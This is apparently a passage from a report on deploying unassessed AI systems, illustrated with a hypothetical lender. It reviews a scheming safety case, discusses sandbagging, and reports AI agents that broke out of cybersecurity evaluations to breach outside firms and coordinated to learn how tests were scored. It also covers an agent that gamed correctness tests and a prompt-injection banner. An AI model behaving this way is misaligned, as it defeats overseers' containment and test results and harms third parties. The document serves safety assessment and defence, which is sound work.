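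Agreement among the 25 reviews is weaker support for monitoring than it seems. El Arab and colleagues point out that many of the reviews may draw on the same frameworks and policy documents, so repeated recommendations are not independent confirmation. A lender that proposes to replace its trial with monitoring therefore has little evidence to cite on how many harms monitoring catches.

Some of the reviews contain findings that affect how the lender should monitor. Guo and colleagues found that researchers reported a loss of calibration over time more often than a loss of ranking ability. A model can still rank risky applicants above safe ones even though applicants it gives a 5 per cent chance of default now default 10 per cent of the time. If the lender approves everyone below a fixed predicted risk, it will then make too many bad loans, and an analyst who checks only the ranking will not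 notice.

Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed 75 silent trials, in which a hospital runs a model on current patients' data without letting it affect their care. Performance often fell when a model moved from old data to live data. The lender should therefore expect its model to perform somewhat worse in use than in its trial on old applications.

Waiting for user reports is not enough either. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's adverse event database and no matching safety notice in the European records. Someone must have found those faults in another way, presumably the manufacturer in most cases.

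### Silent updates

Monitoring is harder still if the system changes without the user's knowledge. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects the behaviour users see, without corresponding public disclosure. The provider may have changed the model itself or only something around it, such as the standing instructions, a safety filter or the software that decides which model handles a request.

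In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published an audit of nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven companies that host other firms' models. They used only what an outsider can see, which meant documentation, terms of service and the standard interfaces that customers' software connects to. On average, the nine providers scored 16.4 points out of a possible 37. Some of the results were as follows:

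| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that always refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the model in service is the one evaluated | 0 |

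Most of the providers evaluate their models and publish the results, but customers cannot link those results to the system they are using. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

A model can also change unnoticed while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. It announced them, so they were not silent under the definition, but a lender that requested the model by that name and did not read the announcements would have switched models repeatedly without changing its own code.

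After an update, an organisation can be left with strong evidence about a system it no longer uses. Suppose the lender's trial covered 3,000 applications without a failure, which puts the failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the vendor then changes a filter, that figure applies to the new system only to the extent that it behaves like the old one, which the lender has not measured. If the chance of such a change is one in ten each month (an invented figure), the chance that the lender is still using the tested system after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent.

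The lender can reduce the problem by requesting a fixed version, if the vendor offers one. The vendor may still change the filters or instructions around that version, and false alarms from one of Yang's judges rose sharply although its recorded version had not changed. The lender also has to take the vendor's word that the version is the same, although better verification is technically possible. One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the part of the system covered by the code is identical.

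Repeating the trial is another option, but the provider's contract may not allow it. Six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough that they might cover benchmarking. A bank that tests a model for its own loans is probably not a competitor, though its lawyers may want to confirm this.

The audit measured disclosure and cannot show how often providers make silent updates, because outsiders cannot find undocumented changes by reading the documentation. One person assigned the scores, though a co-author then checked the evidence for them.

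### The review of DeepMind's safety case

An outsider judging a safety case also needs to know which system was tested and how it will be used. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

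The case concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind's argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both *stealth* as good as that of the most skilled people and basic *situational awareness*, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

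Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model must realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The model might therefore fail all nine for the same reason. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly.

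Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If the case was exploratory, many of the gaps they found are reasons not to rely on it yet but do not show that DeepMind released a model on inadequate evidence. They also praise DeepMind for publishing the case and describe the gaps as typical of the field.

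The first part of DeepMind's argument relies on the premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues offer two accidents as counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

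In both cases, the company had a way to push changes straight into important systems, and its ordinary controls let a bad change through without anyone needing to hide it. Knight Capital's software sent about 1,500 orders a second, too fast for anyone to review, so only an automatic limit could have acted in time to prevent most of the loss.

The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind's case concerned deliberate harm, while both of these incidents were accidents. The incidents still make it plausible that a deliberately harmful change could get through without much skill, because controls that miss an honest mistake may also miss disguised sabotage. Another weakness is that Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition of severe harm, because DeepMind gave none. Their financial threshold is $1 billion for a single incident, which CrowdStrike's losses exceed but Knight Capital's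 do not.

### Four ways a good test result can mislead

Barrett and colleagues also argue that product evaluation alone cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm, and that the developer must show its processes and organisation are sound too. They describe four ways a safety case based only on product tests can fail, and consider any one of them enough to undermine confidence in the case. The lender examples are this report's additions.

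| What the developer has not assured | How a good test result can mislead | Equivalent at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management: control over which version is in use | The result does not carry over to later versions | The vendor updates the model after the trial |
| Integrity of the evaluation infrastructure | Faulty test software, or interference by the model, produces a wrong score | The test software counts garbled outputs as correct refusals |
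| Organisational safety governance | Nobody has the authority to keep safeguards in place when they become expensive | Managers cut second readings to meet a sales target |
| Safety culture and competency | Staff design poor tests or do not report mistakes | An analyst sets a pass mark without being able to justify it |

They use CrowdStrike as their example for configuration management because its main product had passed validation before the faulty update went out. They discuss Knight Capital separately, as a failure of oversight, but it also shows the danger of releasing a change without adequate control. In both cases, earlier tests could not have covered the change because it did not yet exist.

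Barrett and colleagues call the four pathways independent, in the sense that each is a separate objection to the safety case. In practice they could share a cause. A company in a hurry might skip regression tests after an update, leave the test software unchecked, overrule its safety staff and hire people without the right experience.

The argument rests on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other established industries, along with the cases above, but it includes no measurement of how much harm better processes would prevent. It is also not independent support for relying less on tests of the model, because one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had already argued for that with Rushby. Even so, it is hard to dispute the first pathway, in which change control keeps a trial relevant for longer. This makes change control and trials complements in the economic sense.

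### When the evaluation itself causes harm

The review, published in April 2026, warned that a model might interfere with its own evaluation. In July, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

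Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of July. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests the company had misconfigured.

In these cases, the harm came from a pre-deployment assessment, which is normally a precaution. Evaluators have to let a model try things to learn what it can do. The more capable the model is, the more the trial depends on architectural safeguards to contain it and on people to notice when those safeguards fail. Weak containment may also make the result invalid, because an agent that learns how the test is scored can score well without the ability or restraint the test was meant to measure.

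Poor containment can also stop evaluation. Anthropic suspended its external cybersecurity evaluations after its incidents, and in September OpenAI said it would pause evaluations in which its most capable models could use tools. These companies could not make up for weak containment with more evaluation, because they needed good containment to evaluate the models safely.

The lender's trial carries a similar but much smaller risk. If the test copy of its system can still send letters, former applicants whose old applications are used in the trial could get letters saying the lender has refused them again. Before the trial, the lender should disconnect the test copy from its mail system and customer records, and it should have somebody watch the trial while it runs.

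### OpenAI's proposal for broader safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases that would cover training, containment and monitoring. DeepMind's published case dealt almost entirely with what a finished model could do in tests. A case with the scope OpenAI proposed would have to begin before the model was finished and include an argument that the developer could hold the model securely while training and testing it.

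The proposal fits the July incident, in which the harm occurred before any decision to deploy. It would also put all three kinds of safeguard in one argument, so a reader could see, for example, whether a developer was relying on monitoring to make up for doubtful containment.

A wider scope does not guarantee better evidence. Outsiders would find it hard to check a claim that staff monitor every training run, for example. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers show reviewers sample logs, monitor outputs, near misses and proof that the controls were operating in the relevant setting. They also want each safety case to state which decision it supports and what changes would invalidate it. If OpenAI's safety cases met these conditions, reviewers could avoid the uncertainty about purpose that limited the review of DeepMind's.

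### Counting failures without counting successes

A single incident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. After July 2026, nobody could reasonably assume that a cybersecurity evaluation will stay within its boundaries just because its designers intended it to. An incident can also reveal a mechanism that no one had thought to test for, such as agents exchanging messages across a barrier.

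Incidents alone do not give a failure rate, because a rate also requires the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. If the three organisations were breached in three separate evaluations, that would suggest one failure in 100 if the company had run 300 similar evaluations, and one in 100,000 if it had run 300,000. The losses at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital do not show how many earlier changes the same controls had handled safely. The device studies do include the total number of devices, but they count recalls rather than faults, so a manufacturer that looks harder for faults may appear to make worse products.

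Incident records also make safeguards look less effective than they are, because nobody reports an error that was caught before it caused harm. Suppose two lenders each receive 200 harmful recommendations a month, and officers stop 20 at one lender and 180 at the other. In every case that reaches the newspapers from either lender, an officer missed the error, so a reader of those stories would conclude that human review fails at both.

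An organisation can record some of these successes. The lender's software could save every recommendation that its rule layer blocked or an officer overturned, and somebody could later judge which would have caused harm. Engineers and hospitals collect near misses for the same reason. The lender would then know how many harmful recommendations each safeguard had stopped. To estimate a miss rate, it would also have to look for harmful recommendations among those that neither safeguard had stopped.

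## Designing a system that has not been assessed before use

Records of caught and missed errors accumulate only once a system is in use. An organisation that launches without an assessment has neither these records nor test results, so it must decide how much to let the system do before it knows how often the system fails or on which cases. The right precautions depend partly on why nobody has assessed the system.

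### Why an assessment may be missing

An assessment can give an organisation grounds for refusing the system, a known error rate, a list of cases the system handles badly (such as the lender's self-employed applicants) and a baseline for detecting changes through monitoring. Which of these the organisation lacks depends on what prevented the assessment.

| Obstacle | Main loss | What could restore it |
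|---|---|---|
| No time | All four, at least for now | A short test at once, then limited use while the full assessment continues |
| No access to the model | The part of the map that depends on how the vendor built the model | A private copy, or an evaluator working inside the developer |
| An update since the assessment | Error rate and baseline | The same tests, run again |
| Tests that do not resemble use | Error rate in real use | A run on live cases that does not affect decisions |
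| A model that behaves differently when tested | Grounds for refusal, because a bad model can pass | Guards that work whatever the model does |
| Harms too rare to measure | Error rate for those harms | Removal of the ability to cause them; records of near misses |

Lack of time is often a weaker reason for skipping assessment than it sounds. By the 3/n rule, if 30 representative cases contain no serious error, the serious error rate is below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If a careful reading takes half an hour, two officers at the lender could read 30 files in a day, which would be enough to rule out a very bad model.

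Lack of access is harder to fix, because the customer needs the vendor's help. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of rented language models. Some of the defences it examines use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from a provider that misuses their data or serves a different model from the one they paid for, but customers cannot adopt these without the provider's cooperation. Another option is a private deployment, common in finance, where the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. The lender could then keep one version for as long as it liked, though it still would not learn what data the vendor trained the model on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who would work inside a developer and check its security controls and its agents' permissions. A single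 lender could not arrange that, but it could ask to see the results.

A system can also pass many tests and still have a serious fault. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose task was to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. The new program was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them on request. More tests with similar values would not have revealed the fault. Krentsel and colleagues trace such failures to two gaps, one between the written requirements and what people want, and the other between the test conditions and the real world. They argue that nobody can certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing setting.

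A model may also behave well only because it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. If they do, more tests of the same kind do not help, and the organisation has to rely on safeguards that work even when the model behaves badly.

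Some harms are so rare that no feasible trial would include one. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no more deadly than the average US driver. Krentsel and colleagues report that the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 occurred in 3 of the 141,006 evaluation runs the company reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including a breach.

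### Limits that need no knowledge of the model

The design should begin with measures that work even if the model is much worse than expected, and give the model more to do only as evidence accumulates. The first measure is to narrow the use. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler tool could do the job or whether the task is needed. The lender could begin with small loans to salaried applicants whose income appears in a payroll record, and continue to send self-employed applicants straight to an officer. Narrowing the use also makes later testing easier, because the test cases have to cover fewer situations. However, it is less fair if the applicants left out wait longer for a decision.

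Next, the designers should remove actions that nobody can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) suggests that agents should prefer drafts, dry runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin. The lender's model could draft a refusal letter but have no means of sending it. If an irreversible action is necessary, a person should approve it first. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In its example, an agent that installs security patches has permission to change any file. When someone asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. The lender's model should not be able to alter the log that the analyst relies on.

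The remaining limits, such as a cap on volume, should assume a pessimistic error rate. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed why a small doubt can matter more than a strong claim. If engineers are 90 per cent sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 100, the average failure rate is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the 10 per cent chance. Better evidence for the 1 in 10 million figure would hardly change this average unless it also reduced the doubt.

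Strigini recommends looking for a "backup claim", a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were false. If other facts showed that even then the system could not fail more than once in 10,000 missions, the average would fall to about 1 in 100,000. The lender can create a backup claim by design. If it limits the model to 1,000 applications a month and $5,000 a loan, the model cannot contribute to more than $5 million of bad loans or 1,000 wrongful refusals a month, however bad it is.

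### Testing the guards when nobody can test the model

The lender can test its guards even if the vendor forbids testing the model. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in restricted environments, describes probes that run before the agent starts. Some attempt each forbidden operation directly and confirm that the system denies it. Others try to get round the restriction, for example by connecting to a numerical network address instead of a named website. A third group confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the software discards the environment and builds a new one. If it cannot put a restriction in place, it does not run the agent.

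To test the repayment cap, the lender could submit one made-up application just above the limit and another just below it. It could also try to get around the cap by entering annual income as monthly income, or by splitting a large loan into two small ones. These tests take minutes, so the lender could repeat them every morning and keep the system switched off if any test failed.

Such tests show that a guard enforces its rule, but they do not measure what share of the model's errors the rule will catch. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that engineers cannot estimate the effectiveness of a self-driving car's safety monitor separately from the particular vehicle. To learn what share its guard will catch, the lender needs errors from its own model, which are safest to collect before the model affects anyone.

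### From parallel running to wider use

Krentsel and colleagues recommend four stages of growing exposure:

1. Replay and simulation use old or artificial cases.
2. In a *shadow deployment*, the system receives live cases but its output affects nobody.
3. A *canary release* applies it to a small group of real users.
4. A gradual release extends it to everyone else, with automatic health checks and a tested way to go back.

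During the lender's shadow deployment, a separate team would read a random sample of files in full and judge the model's recommendations, which the officers would not see. This avoids the problem of tests that do not resemble use, because the cases are real. It may also help detect a model that behaves differently when tested, since the inputs look the same as in ordinary work, but it would not detect one that misbehaves only once it has real authority.

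Shadow running also cannot show how officers react to the advice. To learn this, the lender needs a canary release of perhaps a few dozen applications, in which officers see the recommendations and a second team checks every decision before the letter goes out. The lender should run the shadow stage before staff come to depend on the model, since that dependence ruled out a silent comparison in Wong and colleagues' sepsis study.

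The lender should decide before the first live case how it will expand and what would make it stop, because managers who have already reassigned half their officers will find it hard to judge a borderline result impartially. Bishop and colleagues offer a mathematical basis for such a rule. Ordinary testing cannot establish a car's lifetime accident rate, so they calculate how much further the cars can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed level. They call this distance the *confidence horizon*, and each stretch of safe driving extends it.

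Suppose test cars have driven 1,000 kilometres without an accident and the maker wants a 90 per cent chance of no accident in the next stretch. If every possible accident rate per kilometre was equally likely beforehand, the chance of driving m more kilometres safely after n safe ones is (n+1)/(n+m+1), so that stretch can be at most 111 kilometres long. The assumption that all rates were equally likely is convenient but hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask assessors only for a few constraints that their evidence can support, and calculate the most cautious conclusion consistent with them.

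Evidence that covers a fixed number of cases lasts for less time as use grows. If the lender's evidence covers the next 1,000 applications, it lasts a month at 1,000 applications a month and three days at 10,000. A rule that allows the lender to double its volume every month, regardless of the evidence, could therefore let it process more applications than its evidence covers.

### Restarting after a material change

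An update can send the lender back to an earlier stage, so the lender should define in advance which changes count as material. These would include a new model version, new instructions, a changed filter or a new type of applicant. When a deployed system misbehaves, Krentsel and colleagues recommend that its operators preserve the evidence, determine whether the fault lies in the software, the requirements, the assumptions or the tests, correct it, rerun the tests, and release in stages as before. The same steps suit an update that the lender discovers only because the system's results have changed.

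Some of the evidence about the old version can carry over, but less than one might expect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for a self-driving car that moves to a new setting, assuming 90 per cent confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. With no record from the old setting, 200 scenarios without a failure in the new one give 84.4 per cent confidence in the car's safety. Adding a record of 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting raises this only to about 89.9 per cent, and a longer record would add little.

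*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of a car whose earlier version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and whose engineers are 80 per cent confident that the new version is safer. The new version still needs a great deal of testing of its own to support a very demanding safety claim. Unlike these engineers, the lender does not know what changed, because the vendor made the changes, so it has no basis for 80 or 90 per cent confidence that the new version is at least as good.

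### The evidence for staged release

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 after faulty configuration changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first, on 18 November, disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected about 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare already released software in stages, and each team had to define beforehand what would count as success and what to do if a release failed. Configuration changes did not go through this process, so both faulty changes reached the whole network within seconds. In May 2026 Cloudflare said it had finished work that would have prevented both outages, including safer procedures for configuration changes.

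That is the company's own judgement, and the company changed several things at once, so the case does not show how much staging alone would have helped. Outages are also unusually easy to notice. If a bad change takes down 1 per cent of a network, engineers know within minutes and can spare the rest. If the lender releases a bad model to 1 per cent of its applicants, staging still limits how many people are harmed, but the wrongful refusals may look normal, and the lender will notice them only if somebody checks those cases closely.

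Aviation provides an older precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that Airbus A320-series aircraft had made over 62 million flights, whereas testing before certification might amount to about a thousand. No regulator could have had enough evidence beforehand to predict the safety of all those flights. Regulators need only enough to be confident about the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months are safe, they support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

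This reasoning starts from strong evidence about how the developers built and checked the software. An unassessed model lacks that evidence, so its first stage has to be much smaller. Bishop and colleagues' mathematics also covers only the conditions in which the system has been operating safely. If the lender expands from salaried to self-employed applicants, the conditions change as well as the volume, and the system's earlier record may not apply.

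### Baseline controls for computer-using agents

A computer-using agent operates a browser, files and programs much as a person would. Testing one thoroughly is difficult because it can reach so many situations. Chen and colleagues recommend a "conservative baseline stack" of five controls. They also describe an agent that has to download one invoice from a customer website, where a malicious banner tells it to export the full session history "for troubleshooting". Applied to that agent, the five controls would work roughly as follows:

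| Control | Application to the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Narrow, auditable actions | The agent calls a function that downloads an invoice and does not control the mouse freely |
| Instructions labelled by source | The software marks the banner as website text, not as a request from the user |
| Restricted permissions | The agent cannot upload files to outside services |
| Checks during use, with referral to a person | An export of data waits for approval |
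| Continued testing | Staff repeat the tests when the website or the agent changes |

The controls can partly compensate for one another's failures. If the agent obeys the banner, for instance, it still can't send the data out because it has no upload permission. Chen and colleagues assembled the controls from published research and did not test them as a whole, so nobody knows how much harm they prevent or which one matters most.

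Official and industry advice is similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic advises customers to run such agents in a dedicated virtual machine or container (a sealed-off computing environment) with minimal privileges. It also cites guidelines from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Tencent Cloud, which recommend that organisations establish a security baseline before deployment. All of these bodies draw on the same long-standing principles of computer security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

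The July 2026 breaches provide more direct support. Krentsel and colleagues judge that the evaluators could have contained them by blocking outgoing network connections and access to working credentials. They had the benefit of hindsight, but their judgement is plausible because the agents needed a connection to outside systems to break into them.

Restricted permissions are harder to apply to agents that use a screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that fine-grained limits suit agents whose tools have clearly defined meanings, and that many computer- and browser-using agents lack such tools. An engineer can forbid a function called "send payment", but a mouse click might confirm a payment or close a window. Often a user who may know little about security sets the limits instead of an engineer. Even developers apply the controls unevenly. According to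 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what an agent can reach.

An organisation that cannot assess a computer-using agent should therefore prefer one that works through defined functions, even if it is less versatile.

### The lender's calculation

The figures below are invented. Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a month and will accept no more than 10 serious errors that reach applicants. A serious error is a recommendation that an experienced officer with the full file and plenty of time would call clearly wrong.

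If the model makes a serious error in 1 per cent of cases, it makes 100 a month. The rule layer stops 80 per cent of them, which leaves 20. The officers stop half of those, which leaves 10, so the lender just meets its limit.

Since nobody has assessed the model, its serious error rate could be 10 per cent. It would then make 1,000 serious errors, of which 200 would get past the rule layer and 100 would also get past the officers. To bring that 100 back down to 10, the lender could cut the model's volume to 1,000 applications a month or add another independent check that stops 90 per cent of what the first two miss. Reducing the volume is safer because it doesn't require evidence that a new check works, and the errors that escape two checks are likely to be the hardest to catch.

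A trial can allow the lender to return to processing 10,000 applications. If its staff examine 300 representative cases and find no serious error, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 1 per cent. The lender can then plan for up to 100 serious errors before the checks and 10 after them. At half an hour a file, the trial takes 150 hours, or about a week's work for four people.

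The same arithmetic provides a rule for expansion. After n clean cases, the pessimistic error rate is 3/n, and a tenth of the errors get past both checks, so the number of applications that would let through 10 errors is

permitted monthly volume = 10 / (0.1 × 3/n) ≈ 33n.

The model may handle 1,000 applications a month after 30 clean cases, about 3,300 after 100, and 10,000 after 300. It stays in shadow running while it has no clean cases. A live case counts towards this total only if somebody has examined it closely enough to recognise a serious error.

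Even a fairly good model may fail this trial. A model with a true error rate of 1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 cases without an error, and at a rate of 0.1 per cent the chance is 74 per cent. A lender that expects an occasional error could plan a larger trial from the start, because one error in about 475 cases supports the same 1 per cent limit. The lender must not keep restarting the count until it gets a clean run. If the true rate is 1 per cent and nobody repairs the model between attempts, ten attempts have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one clean run of 300.

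The limit on the error rate is looser for small groups. The 300 cases include only about 30 self-employed applicants, so they can only show that the error rate for that group is below 10 per cent. With 1,000 self-employed applicants a month, the model could make 100 serious errors, and the 10 left after the checks would use up the lender's whole allowance. The lender should not use the model for self-employed applicants until it has examined about 300 of their files.

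When the vendor updates the model, the 1 per cent limit no longer applies. The count goes back to zero, and the lender returns to shadow running until 30 new cases pass. If updates arrive every month, the lender will need those 150 hours of reading every month and should count them as part of the model's cost.

### When the checks overlap or nobody has tested them

The calculation so far assumes that the rule layer stops 80 per cent of errors and that officers stop half of those that reach them. The officers' figure may be too high if the lender measured it on all errors rather than only those that got past the rule layer. In that case, the two checks separately miss 20 and 50 per cent of errors. Under the correlation formula, their joint miss rate is 10 per cent if their misses are independent, 15 per cent if φ is 0.25, and 20 per cent if the officers miss everything that the rule layer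 misses.

Small tests leave a lot of doubt too. Suppose the lender tried each check on 20 planted errors, and the rule layer stopped 16 and the officers 10. With 95 per cent confidence for each figure, the true catch rates could be as low as 60 and 30 per cent. If the lender has not tested the checks at all, a cautious planner assumes they catch nothing.

| What the lender knows about its checks | Errors that get past both | Errors a month at a 1% rate | Errors a month at a 10% rate | Largest safe volume at a 10% rate |
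|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested, independent | 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Well tested separately, φ = 0.25 | 15% | 15 | 150 | 670 |
| Well tested separately, complete overlap | 20% | 20 | 200 | 500 |
| 20 planted errors each, independent | 28% | 28 | 280 | 360 |
| Never tested | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

(The error counts assume 10,000 applications a month, and a safe volume is one that lets through no more than 10 errors.)

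Uncertainty about the checks can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the model. A lender that has never tested its checks can let the model handle only a tenth as many applications as one that has tested them well, so a few days spent testing them with planted errors could be among the best uses of its time. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), from the company Bud Ecosystem, calls an error limit that nobody can defend "a specification target rather than a measured guarantee", and the same description fits an untested 80 per cent catch rate.

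The same work shows why it is hard to predict how much a third or fourth check will add. It compares two mathematical models of repeated attempts to solve a set of problems. In both, each attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time on average, and any two attempts have a correlation of 0.1. In one model, enough attempts solve every problem, but in the other they never solve more than about 53 per cent, because the rest are impossible for that method. Likewise, if the lender knows only how strongly each pair of checks is correlated, it cannot tell which errors would get past all of them.

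### Whether trial use is just late assessment

This design partly postpones assessment rather than replacing it. The shadow run and the 300 cases are an assessment, and by the time the model handles 10,000 applications a month, the lender has done much of what it should have done before launch.

The options differ in who is exposed to errors before the result is known. Suppose that the model's error rate is 10 per cent and that a tenth of its errors get past the checks. If the lender examines 300 old files or runs the model in shadow, it harms nobody. If it tests the model on 300 live applications, about 3 serious errors reach applicants. If it launches at full volume and reviews the results after a month, 100 do. Assessment on old files or in shadow is therefore better where possible, and live use should be kept for questions that only it can answer, such as how officers react to the advice.

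Some late assessment is necessary even after a thorough early one. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of advance assessments that went badly wrong. A lender whose system did very well in a trial should still begin with a small release.

But a system that has to be assessed late still needs some grounds for confidence before launch. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a developer should not put a car on the road that it suspects is too dangerous and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting. Even before a pilot, the developer must judge that the car will probably be safe enough at that scale. It should then investigate near misses, which are usually much more common than crashes, to find problems before many people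 are hurt. The lender's near misses are the serious errors that its rule layer or officers catch. If there are 50 in the first 100 cases, the lender should stop the trial even though no applicant has yet received a wrong decision.

### When no compensation is enough

An organisation should not use an unassessed system if any of these conditions holds:

- A single error could do harm that nobody would accept, and no guard outside the model can prevent it. A cap on volume makes a disaster less likely in any one month, but it could still happen on the first case.
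- Nobody can recognise a serious error in time to act. The organisation then can't measure its checks, and a small release gives no warning before a large one.
- The vendor can change the model without notice, and the organisation can neither prevent this nor detect it. Evidence about one version then never supports expansion, and the organisation has to stay at the volume that it would allow a model it knows nothing about.
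- The pessimistic calculation leaves too little volume to be worthwhile. With untested checks, the lender could process only 100 applications a month, which might not cover the cost of running the system.
- The law requires the assessment and no exception applies.

Shadow running is still possible in most of these cases because it exposes nobody to the model's decisions, though it requires a secure place to run the model.

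Refusal also has drawbacks, so the organisation should compare the system with what it would otherwise use. In an emergency with no adequate alternative, a poorly understood system may be better than none. The lender, however, already has officers and an old scorecard to handle its applications, so it can wait the week it takes to read 300 files.
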